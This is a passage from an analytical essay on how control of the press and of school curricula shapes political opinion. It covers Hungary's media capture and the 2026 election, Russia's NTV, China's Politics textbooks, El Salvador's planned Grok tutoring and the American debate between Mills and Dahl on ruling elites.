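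*The Restructuring of the Hungarian Media System* (Urbán, 2024) argues that the interaction of these measures transformed the market, not any single one. State advertising, for instance, would have helped Fidesz less if its allies had owned no media outlets to advertise in.

### How much of the press?

Many accounts of Hungary cite a figure of 77.8 per cent, often as the share of the media that Orbán controlled. It comes from Mertek Media Monitor's *Fidesz friendly media dominate everywhere* (2019), which explains the figure more carefully than most people who quote it. Mertek grouped companies' 2017 revenues by who owned the companies when KESMA began. KESMA had nearly 39 per cent of the private market for news and public affairs. Including other pro-government companies, chiefly TV2, raised the share to 64 per cent. Mertek then added the public broadcaster's budget of 94 billion forints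 (about €300 million) to both the pro-government total and the market total, which brought the share to 77.8 per cent.

Those percentages imply a private market of about 151 billion forints, of which pro-government companies took about 97 billion. The public broadcaster's budget, which no reader or advertiser had chosen to pay, therefore made up nearly half of the pro-government total.

Revenue is also a poor measure of attention, because state advertising can give an outlet a larger share of revenue than of audience. Barki and colleagues put independent media at only 23.6 per cent of revenues in 2024, yet call them extremely popular. The government maintained that right-wing and left-wing media were roughly in balance. Telex's *Orbán’s influence on the media is without rival in Hungary* (2021) explains that officials counted every outlet without government ties as an opposition outlet. Telex,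 an independent news site, concluded that the government directly controlled at least half of the political press, whether measured by revenue, reach or circulation. Half is the safer estimate, and even that would be remarkable in a country with free elections.

Control of the outlets shaped what they broadcast. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), the report of the Council of Europe's parliamentary observers, gives shares of airtime on the main public channel during the 2026 campaign. The government received about 43 per cent and Fidesz another 22 per cent, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Tisza received about 29 per cent, mostly in a negative tone. The private channels RTL and ATV were more balanced.

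### What one channel was worth in Russia

None of this proves that the coverage won votes. Benedek (2024), in *Transforming the Political Public Sphere*, argues that manipulation of public debate played a crucial role in Fidesz's victories. He may be right, but this is hard to test in Hungary because the captured press reached the whole country at about the same time.

Russia's election in December 1999 provided a better test. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Reception depended largely on transmitters inherited from a Soviet educational channel, whose locations had not been chosen with the 1999 election in mind. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares the results in places with and without the signal, allowing for other differences between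 them. Access to NTV lowered the vote for Unity, the government's party, by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. Places that would later receive NTV had not voted differently in 1995, before the channel spread, which makes it less likely that they were already more liberal. In a separate survey, people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than others who had held the same voting intentions a month earlier.

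These are large effects, given that Unity won only about 23 per cent nationally. But Unity was about three months old, so Russians had little to judge it by except television, whereas Hungarians had known Orbán for more than thirty years. NTV's owner also favoured some of the opposition parties, so the study measures the effect of adding a rival partisan channel. Honest news might sway fewer people or different ones.

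In 2001 the gas company Gazprom, whose largest shareholder was the Russian state, took over the television channel NTV on terms that suited the government. Russell had covered this link between control of a raw material and control of the press in half a sentence.

### Constituencies and universities

Fidesz also used its majorities to rewrite the election rules. Voters choose 106 of the 199 members of parliament in single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the other 93 from party lists, with a compensation rule that has repeatedly favoured the largest party. A party can run a national list only if it nominates candidates in at least 71 constituencies. In 2024 parliament redrew many of the constituency boundaries, taking seats away from Budapest, without independent experts or real consultation. Hispán thinks population changes may have justified a review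 but objects to how parliament carried it out.

In 2021 parliament transferred most of the state universities to foundations, together with buildings and other property. The government chose the first trustees, many of them ministers or allies, and the boards could then fill their own vacancies. Russell had noticed that the directors of large corporations did the same. The arrangement would have let Fidesz keep some control over the universities after losing office. In response, the European Union stopped making new research and student-exchange grants to universities under such boards. Nobody has shown that the transfer changed how students vote.

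### The result

Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, was a former Fidesz official. Turnout reached 79.56 per cent. It had not exceeded 70.5 per cent in any earlier election since the first free one in 1990, according to the statistical office's *Országgyűlési választások Magyarországon* (KSH, 2026). Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) reports the election office's final list votes, and Hispán gives the division of seats.

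| Party | List votes | Share | Constituency seats | List seats | All seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 141 |
| Fidesz and its Christian Democrat ally | 2,458,337 | 38.6% | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Mi Hazánk (radical right) | 358,372 | 5.6% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Early reports gave Tisza 138 seats. Postal, embassy and transferred votes then added three more, according to Szakacs (2026) in *Magyar’s parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count*. Some analysts put Tisza's share at 55.8 per cent because they count only the list votes cast in Hungary. This excludes the postal votes from abroad, about 84 per cent of which went to Fidesz.

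The electoral law that had greatly helped Fidesz now worked against it. In 2022 Fidesz won 135 seats with 54.1 per cent of the list vote. In 2026 Tisza won 141 seats with a slightly smaller share.

### Why Fidesz lost

The simplest explanation for Orbán's defeat is that people were poorer and angrier, but a full explanation must also account for why he could no longer persuade them to blame others. Hispán lists stagnation, exceptionally high inflation, falling living standards and worse public services. Orbán agreed in part, telling an interviewer that reports of the wealth of businessmen close to Fidesz had probably contributed to his defeat, though he did not comment on whether they were accurate. Hardship had not led to his defeat before. Political Capital, a Budapest think tank, points out that for years he had persuaded voters to blame Brussels, migrants, the financier George Soros or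 Ukraine.

One answer begins in February 2024, when the news site 444 revealed that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Many pro-government outlets ignored the story for a week, but protests spread. Novák resigned, and so did the former justice minister, Judit Varga, who was Magyar's ex-wife. Magyar then gave an interview to Partizán, an independent YouTube channel. The interview has since had more than 2.7 million views in a country of 9.5 million people. Hungary's free outlets already reached enough people to make the pro-government outlets' silence look ridiculous, whereas Peru's Canal N had needed the bribed channels to reach most people.

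Magyar was also hard to dismiss. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) argues that earlier challengers came from a divided left that rural voters disliked, whereas Magyar claimed the same patriotic ground as Fidesz and accused the party of abandoning it. Tisza took 30 per cent of the vote in the European election of June 2024, months after he entered politics. A year later the polling firm Medián found that 53 per cent of Hungarians thought him competent to be prime minister, against 44 per cent for Orbán. It also found that 42 per cent expected Tisza to win, while 38 per cent expected Fidesz to. Political Capital considers this shift in expectations very important, because many voters who disliked Orbán had previously thought it pointless to oppose him.

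Magyar then toured the country, including villages where the mayor might control public-works jobs and the local radio carried government propaganda. Ésik, a Budapest lawyer and democracy activist, describes people there keeping their faces blank whenever politics came up. Once Tisza signs hung in the windows of ordinary houses, the villagers discovered how many of their neighbours felt as they did. Russell's railway shareholders never made that discovery about one another. Nobody has measured this effect, but the election results are consistent with it. Fidesz had won 87 of the 106 constituencies in 2022 but kept only ten in 2026, losing most of its strongholds in the poor north-east.

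Ésik goes further and says Orbán kept his base but new voters outnumbered it. This understates Fidesz's losses. The party won about 3.06 million list votes in 2022 and 2.46 million in 2026, a drop of one in five. If those 600,000 people all stayed at home, Tisza would have won even if Fidesz had kept their votes, but if they all switched to Tisza, they decided the election.

Fidesz also lost most of its advantage in online advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, the party and its affiliates spent €9.2 million on political advertisements on Google and Meta, 87 per cent of all such spending in Hungary. The two American companies then stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union, a decision in which Hungarians had no vote. In the last week of the campaign, Fidesz politicians posted about two and a half times as much as Tisza's but received 3.5 million fewer reactions.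 Reactions come mostly from people who are already convinced, so they measure enthusiasm better than persuasion.

Fidesz centred its campaign on the claim that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Surveys by Policy Solutions found that 46 per cent of Hungarians saw an immediate threat of war in 2025, but only 29 per cent did in 2026. In a Political Capital survey, 78 per cent of government supporters believed that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, while 62 per cent of the whole population rejected the claim. Fidesz also published videos made with AI. In one, a little girl waits for her father, and soldiers then execute him. Political Capital found that 90 per cent of people considered such material unacceptable in politics, and took this as a sign that the videos had probably failed, but people can disapprove of a video and still worry about what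 it shows. Over a third of those who had seen manipulative AI content said it had misled them.

Political Capital's last explanation is that the leaders believed their own publicity. Pollsters close to the government kept reporting comfortable leads, and one Fidesz politician admitted afterwards, "We deceived ourselves". If so, Russell overlooked a drawback of controlling the news, which is that leaders who silence criticism may also lose their best source of warnings. But Ésik acknowledges that he and many other critics of Orbán did not dare believe Medián's figures either, so some of the misjudgment came from sixteen years of Fidesz victories and had little to do with propaganda.

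Magyar was ahead of Orbán on competence by June 2025, before the advertising stopped and before the worst of the war videos. Neither can explain how he took the lead, though both may have affected its size. The living standards, the scandal and the arrival of a plausible alternative came earlier and are probably most of the explanation.

### Did the voters find an open door or break one down?

Some people conclude from the result that the system was never truly closed. They can point to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), which reports that voters had a genuine choice and candidates could campaign freely. The observers rated the voting positively in 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited, and Orbán conceded the same night. Independent journalism had also survived, partly on gifts from readers and taxpayers. In 2025 Fidesz introduced a bill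 to fine and ban organizations that took foreign money, then suspended it. The Reuters Institute in Oxford notes that this attack brought independent outlets record donations. Fidesz had the seats to pass the bill, and presumably would have done so if it had been prepared to close the system completely.

PACE's *Hungary's parliamentary elections*, a summary of Hispán's report, takes the opposite view in its title, which describes citizens who "broke through a captured system". On this view, only an exceptionally large opposition could win against public money, biased television and altered constituency boundaries. A more serious allegation emerged shortly before the vote, when a former police captain told the investigative site Direkt36 that the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit moles in Tisza and had used a police unit meant for child-abuse cases as cover. Hispán writes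 that an uneven field is not acceptable just because voters overcame it.

The second reading is unproven on winning office, because Tisza's 14.6-point win doesn't show whether a five-point win would have been enough. It is much stronger on what happens afterwards. Fidesz had put many rules into laws that only a two-thirds majority can change, and its appointees held long terms. The elected members of the national election commission, for example, were due to stay until September 2031. Magyar needed 133 seats to change the system. With 120, he would have become prime minister, but Fidesz could still have largely obstructed the state, and Orbán would have kept much of his power.

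### Did strong feeling beat the press?

Russell's exception for strong popular passions applies only if the passion was visible before the vote. In Hungary it was visible in the protests of February 2024, the European election that June and Medián's poll a year later. Russell's defenders can therefore argue that his theory allows for the 2026 result.

The case also supports the distinction his argument seemed to need, between feelings people can check against experience and feelings they cannot. In 2022 Hungarians voted less than six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Orbán won by promising peace. Nobody could yet know whether his opponents would bring war, as he claimed. By 2026 the war had gone on for four years without reaching Hungary, and people knew what food cost and how long they waited in hospitals. The press could still frighten Fidesz's own supporters with Ukraine, but it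 could not persuade other voters to disregard what they paid for food. Events in the war may also have calmed people, so the surveys do not isolate the effect of experience.

Russell's exception omits the need for a credible alternative to the government. Hungarian inflation passed 25 per cent early in 2023, and many people were angry, but no opposition party gained much from it. Voters acted on their feelings after someone they could imagine governing appeared. Russell also wrote that the public might get its way on single questions, perhaps leaving the same leaders in charge of everything else. The Hungarians removed the leaders, and his theory does not explain when voters will go that far.

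### What Tisza did with two thirds

The new parliament met on 9 May 2026 and elected Magyar prime minister. His government ended the long state of emergency on 14 May, and in June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Tisza also introduced a bill to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office. Orbán had set up the office in 2023, and it had investigated journalists and civic groups.

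The pro-Orbán press began to break up before most of this happened. Reuters (2026) reported in mid-May that prominent outlets had pushed out senior figures and that one flagship news programme had ended. KESMA's outlets stood to lose the state advertising they had relied on. Supporters of the new government are pleased, but its critics should be equally worried that media dependent on public money can collapse as soon as someone else controls that money.

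Within hours of his victory, Magyar promised to suspend the public news service until it could report impartially. In June his party introduced a law on public media, which passed by 145 votes to 39. Under the law, as Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria* describes it, MTI becomes a separate agency again, and a new company runs radio and television. A council of nine owns both and chooses their directors in open competition. The governing party nominates three members, the opposition three and media organizations three, and nobody who has held party office in the past five years may serve. A Press Fund will support independent private outlets.

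On paper this is a great improvement, because no party can fill the council alone. But the bill also dismissed the existing heads of public media and put the culture minister in charge until their successors arrived, according to Topky's *Strana Tisza chce vrátiť verejnoprávne médiá maďarskej verejnosti*. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, found that the bill followed European practice in many respects but kept some rules that a government could abuse to undermine newsrooms. Portfolio.hu's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) criticized the bill, which individual members had introduced, for its speed and its loopholes. Journalists' associations welcomed the law but wanted parties to have less influence over the supervisory bodies, according to ExtraDienst's *Ungarn reformiert Mediengesetz*. In early November the new companies were taking shape and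 planning to cut up to 160 jobs. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) judged that the reform had both written independence into law and centralized control.

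## Schools: what control of the curriculum changes

As with Hungary's universities, it is usually hard to tell whether a change in schooling altered anyone's politics, because governments that rewrite textbooks tend to change other things at the same time. But the Chinese government rewrote its senior high school Politics textbooks on a timetable that let researchers separate the books' effect from most other changes.

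### China's new Politics books

Four provinces adopted the new books in 2004, and others followed each year until the last five in 2010. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used these differences in timing. In each province, the last pupils to enter high school before the change spent three years with the old books, and those who entered a year later spent three years with the new ones. The university entrance exam tested each group on its own books.

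The government stated its purpose openly. The chair of the committee that rewrote the course called the textbook "the spiritual material that the country provides for its students". Cantoni and colleagues counted 11 uses of "democracy" in the old books in their sample and 282 in the new ones, while uses of "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. The new books urge pupils to cherish their voting rights, but also teach that political participation is orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party.

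In the spring of 2013 the researchers emailed a questionnaire to every undergraduate at Peking University, offering about $9.50 and a chance to win an iPad. The 1,954 who completed it (18.6 per cent) came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Thirteen of those provinces changed their textbooks during those years.

Simply comparing users of the two sets would mislead, because those with the new books were younger and more often came from provinces that had changed early, which tended to be richer. So the researchers compared changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that average trust in officials rises from 3.1 to 3.4 between two successive year groups in a province that switched books between them, and from 3.2 to 3.3 in a province that did not. The estimated effect of the books is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. For all provinces and years together, the equation is

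y = γ + δ + βN + ε.

Here y is a student's answer, γ adjusts for the year the student entered high school, and δ adjusts for the province. N is 1 for the new books and 0 for the old, β is the effect of the new books, and ε covers everything else about the student. The estimate would be wrong if something else changed in each province in the same year as the books and affected only the younger pupils. Cantoni and colleagues checked school spending and changes of provincial leader, and neither altered the results.

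The table gives the shifts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' answers spread. A positive figure is a shift towards the view the government wanted.

| Attitude or behaviour | Shift | p-value | p-value, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, courts, police and army | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.062 |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | 0.16 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
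| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Doubt about ordinary people's political judgement | 0.16 | 0.067 | 0.190 |
| Doubt about free markets | 0.19 | 0.034 | 0.074 |
| Sense of unity with ethnic minorities | 0.06 | 0.401 | 0.550 |
| Feeling Chinese more than a world citizen | 0.07 | 0.510 | 0.568 |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | 0.104 | 0.166 |
| Voting and joining political groups | 0.08 | 0.376 | 0.480 |
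| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | 0.006 | 0.054 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a shift at least this large if the books had no effect. The stricter test allows for influences that students from one province share across year groups. Cantoni and colleagues write that it does not affect their conclusions, which slightly overstates how well the results hold up. Under this test, only the results on Chinese democracy and on honest officials meet the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the result on trust narrowly misses it.

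The pattern across the rows is more convincing than any single row. Trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organizations and people in general did not change, so the books had not made students more trusting overall. The researchers also gave a paper questionnaire to 347 students who had ignored the email, and again found more trust in government. The result on ordinary people's judgement was quite different in this second survey, and is probably best disregarded.

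A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Trust in local government rose by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. These effects are much smaller than what Russell imagined, which was scientists who could make children believe that snow is black. But the shift came from one school subject, and it was still present up to four years after the students had finished with the books.

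### What the books failed to change

Repetition alone does not explain which attitudes changed. The term for the Chinese ethnic group, which includes the Han majority and the minorities, appears once in the old textbooks and 100 times in the new ones, but students' sense of unity with minorities hardly changed. The new textbooks covered the environment only briefly, and students' concern for it may even have fallen. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students thought protecting the environment would slow economic growth, which the government also wanted.

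Hungarian voters seemed to hold on to beliefs they could check against experience. Chinese students' answers about bribery give this idea mixed support. Students with the new books were no less likely to say that people need to bribe doctors, whom most families meet, but they were somewhat less likely to say it of schools, which they knew even better. None of these differences is reliable by itself.

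The researchers also report persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who adopt a belief because of a message, among those who would not otherwise have held it. Without the new books, about 64 per cent of the students would have doubted free markets, leaving 36.2 per cent to persuade. The books raised the share of doubters by 8.7 percentage points, so the persuasion rate is 8.7/36.2, or 24 per cent. The median rate across all the questions was 8 per cent. Cantoni and colleagues consider this large beside the 3 to 8 per cent that others have estimated for Fox News, though they also cite a rate of 65 per cent for the Russian channel NTV's message against the government's party. The television figures measure votes, while the textbook figures mostly measure survey answers.

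Students may also have learned what to say without believing it. The researchers reply that no exam had asked about trust in officials, and that 65 per cent of respondents gave local government a middling score or worse. That makes widespread pretence unlikely, though some students may still have pretended. Pretence would also help a government, because students who disagreed would struggle to find one another, like Russell's railway shareholders.

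It is less clear whether the books changed behaviour. Students at Peking University had few chances to vote, and their political activity did not measurably change. In a separate survey of older and educated Chinese, people who trusted local officials protested less. Cantoni and colleagues calculate from this that the new books would make students 15 to 20 per cent less likely to join a protest or refuse to pay taxes. But people who trust officials may have less to protest about, so raising trust through a textbook might not have the same effect.

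### Would it work in a democracy?

All Chinese provinces except Shanghai used the same Politics textbooks, and a pupil's university place could depend on learning them. Chinese newspapers and television would seldom contradict the books. A democratic government might put the same sentences about honest officials into its textbooks, but pupils would also see news of officials on trial, and the next government could rewrite the textbooks.

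One finding is weak evidence against this reassurance. Students who followed foreign media held different political views from the rest, but the books did not have a significantly different effect on them. However, a sample of this size could easily miss a real difference, and a foreign website that a few students read is a poor substitute for a free national press.

The choice of university could also have skewed the result in either direction. Peking University admits the pupils who learned their textbooks best, which could make the effect look larger than it was across China. But it also has a reputation for liberal students who are critical of the government, and they should have been harder to persuade. Pressure in schools can also backfire. Cantoni and colleagues cite Vasiliki Fouka's research on the United States after the First World War, where bans on German in schools were meant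 to assimilate German-Americans but had the opposite effect.

### Why rulers built schools

China's government could use schools in this way because nearly every child attended one. Mass schooling often came before democracy, contrary to the common explanation that poor people won the vote and then demanded schools. Paglayan (2021), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, tested that explanation on 109 countries between 1820 and 2010. In three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, a majority of children were already enrolled in primary school five to ten years before the transition. In the 33 European and Latin American countries with the most detailed records, central governments first intervened in primary schooling an average of 107 years before democracy.

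Earlier researchers found that democracy raised enrolment, and Paglayan can reproduce their result. When she compares each country only with its own past, enrolment is about 30 percentage points higher under democracy. But enrolment was also rising in dictatorships, and once she accounts for the worldwide trend, the difference is −2.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Voters' demand did matter in the remaining quarter of countries, where most children had no school place when democracy arrived. In those countries, primary enrolment rose with democracy under two of her three measures of democracy.

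These dates show that voters were not the main cause, but they don't show what the rulers wanted. *Education or Indoctrination?* (Paglayan, 2022) argues that rulers wanted obedience, and became willing to fund schools to get it after a revolt frightened them. Frederick II of Prussia, who made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, wanted country children to learn enough that they would "neither steal nor murder", but not so much that they would leave for the cities.

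Paglayan's broader evidence covers 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. In the twelve that had a civil war under an undemocratic government, primary schools enrolled an average of 20 per cent of children before the war. Within 20 years of its outbreak, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in countries without a civil war. Banking crises had no such effect, so rulers were not simply reacting to any emergency. Paglayan acknowledges that countries with civil wars may have been changing in other ways too.

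Her most detailed study is of Chile, where bills for a national school system failed in 1843 and 1849. In January 1859, radical liberals in Atacama, a mining province, led a rebellion against President Manuel Montt. They wanted lower taxes on copper and silver exports, a weaker presidency and less Church involvement in the state. The rebels outnumbered the government's forces four to one at first, but lost in May. Montt had mentioned primary schooling briefly and with satisfaction in his speeches to Congress in 1857 and 1858. A month after the war, he blamed the rebellion on the "evil passions and ignorance of the masses" and called a system of common schools Congress's most urgent task.

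Congress passed the law in 1860. When the government began to carry it out in 1863, it concentrated on Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26 per cent fewer primary schools if it had not rebelled. Few new schools went to provinces where the army had easily put down the revolt. The side with the army had fought the side with the raw materials, and it then decided what the miners' children would learn. This conflict does not fit Russell's assumption that the people who held a country's weapons and raw materials wanted the same things.

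### Industry, concessions and foreign wars

The main rival explanation is that schooling expanded because factories needed skilled workers. Paglayan accepts this for the Soviet Union in the 1930s and for East Asia in the 1950s. But Prussia expanded schooling before it had much industry, while England, which industrialized first, lagged behind the rest of Europe. In Chile, the neighbouring province of Coquimbo also mined copper and silver, but its rebels had been easy to defeat and its schools did not grow similarly.

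The new schools seem an unlikely concession to the rebels, because the rebels objected to the Church's influence and the government taught their children Catholic doctrine. School inspectors also kept complaining that parents were indifferent. Foreign war is a poor explanation too, since Atacama's schools grew fastest in 1864, when Chile was at peace. The spread of ideas from Europe can't explain the timing by itself. Chile's government had already acted on those ideas in the 1840s and 1850s, when it founded a college for primary teachers and subsidized some municipal schools, but Congress passed no national school law until after the civil war.

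These answers are persuasive for Chile, but much of the argument there depends on one province and a few speeches. A president who already favoured schools would naturally have cited the rebellion to win over a frightened Congress. Governments elsewhere also took control of schools by other routes. In *The Political Origins of Primary Education Systems*, Ansell and Lindvall (2013) find that, between 1870 and 1939, one route to centralized schooling was through liberal and social democratic governments.

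Paglayan (2022) limits her claim to what rulers intended, and leaves open whether schooling made anyone obedient. Her later book, *Raised to Obey*, argues that disciplining children is still at the core of how most public schools operate, according to the conference page *Implications of "Raised to Obey" for the study of autocracies*. That claim needs evidence from present-day classrooms, because later governments can use old institutions for new purposes.

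### Grok in El Salvador's schools

On 11 December 2025 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a plan to put xAI's chatbot, Grok, into the country's public schools. xAI (2025) promised "curriculum-aligned tutoring" for more than a million pupils in over 5,000 schools within two years. Teachers will also use the company's tools to plan lessons and grade work, according to Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan*.

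El Salvador's government and xAI share control of what the tutor teaches. Werner (2025), in *xAI and El Salvador Launch National AI Tutoring Initiative for Public Schools*, reports that they will develop it together on top of Grok. The official curriculum can fix the topics, but xAI trains the model that writes the answers. Anyone with a copy of China's Politics textbooks could count how often they mentioned democracy. A chatbot can give every pupil a different answer, and its maker can change the underlying model without printing a new edition, so outsiders would need records of the conversations to know what it had taught.

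xAI said the programme would help develop frameworks for the responsible use of AI in classrooms, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *xAI, El Salvador announce world's first nationwide AI education program*, so these safeguards were still to come. A news report, *El Salvador to use Elon Musk's Grok in public education*, reported that Grok was under investigation in France over alleged Holocaust denial. It also described Bukele's wider school reform, which stresses discipline and courtesy and bans "inclusive language". Coming after years of gang violence, the reform looks a little like the pattern Paglayan describes, though gang violence is not rebellion and parents may want orderly schools for their own reasons.

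The figures for schools and pupils are targets. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (April 2026) still presented them as expectations. Bukele has had to retreat from an ambitious technology plan before. He made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but the legislature made its use voluntary in 2025 under pressure from the International Monetary Fund.

The announcement is not evidence that Grok will change pupils' political beliefs. If some schools receive it a year before others, researchers could repeat the Chinese comparison, provided the government publishes the dates and lets them question pupils. Without such a study, predictions that the tutor will make young Salvadorans more loyal to Bukele, or more sympathetic to Musk's opinions, rest on an analogy with textbooks. A chatbot might influence pupils less than a textbook because they can argue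 with it, or more because they may trust it more than a book that everyone knows the government wrote.

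## The United States: do a few people decide?

Prosecutors in Peru could use signed receipts to show who controlled the judges and the television channels. Americans who suspect that a few people run their country have no comparable evidence. They have argued since the 1950s about what would count as proof, and this debate has produced the best-developed tests for distinguishing democratic control from formal democracy.

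### Mills and the three hierarchies

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills asked who controlled the United States, much as Michels had asked who controlled a party. He answered that the people at the top of the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch made the most important decisions, such as dropping the atomic bomb or going to war in Korea. In his account, Congress, unions and local interests fought over lesser matters and often blocked one another, and most citizens had little say in either kind of decision.

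Mills did not think these people needed to conspire. Many had attended the same schools and joined the same clubs. A general might retire to a company's board, and a corporate lawyer might run a government department. Above all, the United States had kept a huge military in peacetime, and supplying it gave generals and executives common interests. Russell had simply assumed that the holders of weapons and of raw materials wanted the same things, whereas Mills gave a reason why they might. Military contracts may now give generals and AI companies common interests too.

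He also thought Americans were turning from a public, where people can answer back and about as many express opinions as receive them, into a mass, where a few speak and the rest listen. This is close to Russell's account of the large newspapers, but it also covers television.

### Dahl's conditions

Mills's evidence consisted mostly of careers and positions, which establish who could have decided but not who did. In 1958 the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl complained that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, who had asked well-informed residents of Atlanta who held power there, had "seriously attempted to examine an array of specific cases". Domhoff, a sociologist in Mills's tradition, quotes the remark and objects that Dahl turned a dispute about substance into one about method. But Dahl's method was useful. He said that anyone who claims an elite rules must establish three things:

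1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of important decisions on which its preferences conflict with those of any other likely group.
3. In those cases, the elite regularly gets its way.

Peru comes close to meeting all three. Montesinos and his allies were a known group, the opposition legislators had won their seats as opponents of Fujimori, and enough of them changed their votes to give him a majority.

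Dahl also warned against concluding too quickly that a group rules. A group may have the resources to rule but never act together. It may have more influence than anyone else and still lose often, or dominate one subject and be powerless on the next. He also disliked how believers in a ruling elite, when the visible leaders turn out not to rule, can always say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and others behind those.

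In *Who Governs?* (1961) Dahl applied his method to New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 150,000 people. He traced who had started the successful proposals and who had stopped the failed ones in three areas: urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. Only about 5 per cent of the city's leading business people and its socially prominent citizens belonged to both groups. Business leaders sat on redevelopment committees but took almost no part in running the schools. Hardly anyone apart from the mayors had much direct influence in more than one of these areas. Dahl concluded that New Haven was unequal but that its inequalities were dispersed, so people who lacked money might have votes, time or popularity.

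Ordinary citizens rarely took part, though Dahl thought politicians had to anticipate what would anger them. When a developer wanted to put up cheap metal houses in a working-class district in 1953, residents who normally ignored city politics organized against him and won. Russell's exception for strong passions would cover their campaign.

None of this refutes Mills, who wrote about wars, not about who ran a city's schools. Even the New Haven findings are disputed. Domhoff went through Dahl's interview notes and other local records, and argued in a 1978 book that business leaders and Yale had shaped redevelopment before the mayor took credit for it.

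### Issues that never come up, and wants that never form

Dahl chose subjects on which people were already making decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that a powerful group may work to keep a subject from reaching that stage, in which case counting votes won't reveal the group's power. It can do this by reinforcing customs and procedures that make complaints seem improper, or by being so powerful that nobody thinks complaining is worthwhile.

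Matthew Crenson found a way to test this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He compared East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had filthy air. East Chicago, where several companies made steel, passed a law against smoke in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962. The company did little openly to prevent a law, but Crenson argued that its reputation was enough because officials expected it to object. Someone applying Dahl's method to Gary in 1955 would have found no decision about smoke to study. The two towns may have differed in other ways, but East Chicago at least provides a baseline for judging Gary's inaction.

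Dahl and his critics both looked for people who wanted something and did not get it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes pointed out that there are no such people to find when someone can shape what others want. He named control of information and upbringing as ways to shape wants. These correspond to Russell's press and schools, and the result would be the subservient democracy Russell described.

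To test Lukes's claim, researchers have to establish what people would have wanted if nobody had influenced them, and counting votes can't show that. An analyst who decides what people "really" want can find domination anywhere. Lukes suggested watching how people behave when the powerful have less control over them.

Dahl had anticipated the problem in 1958. If the manufactured agreement never breaks, he wrote, nobody can tell who rules and who obeys. If it does break, researchers can study cases to find the point at which one group proposes and vetoes while the others respond. This is a good answer on method, but it offers little comfort to anyone living under an agreement that lasts fifty years. The Chinese textbooks and the Russian television transmitters are intermediate cases, in which researchers can measure how far one message moved people's opinions or votes, but not how much of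 a whole country's outlook came from above.

### 1,779 policy questions

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page came closest to applying Dahl's conditions to the whole country, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against the change, and how strongly. They counted a proposal as a success if the government adopted it within four years.

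The table gives their main estimates. Each figure is roughly the change in the probability of adoption when a group moves from the least support to the most.

| Group | Considered alone | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elite | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. Citizens' preferences seem to matter a good deal when considered alone, but their effect almost vanishes once the preferences of the other two groups are held constant. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five of the better-off favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did.

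An invented example helps explain the fall from 0.64 to 0.03. Suppose a government considers 100 proposals and adopts exactly those that the rich favour.

| Who is in favour | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 45 | 45 |
| Only the rich | 5 | 5 |
| Only average citizens | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 45 | 0 |

The government adopts every one of these 100 proposals that the rich favour and rejects every one they oppose, whatever average citizens want. Average citizens favour 50 of the proposals, and the government adopts 45 of those. They oppose the other 50, and it adopts only five. They get what they want on 90 proposals out of 100 without having any influence, because the rich happen to agree with them. Anyone who looked only at average citizens' opinions would call this an excellent democracy.

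The example also shows the method's weak point, which is that the whole conclusion depends on ten of the hundred proposals. The other ninety give no evidence about who is in charge.

### What the critics found

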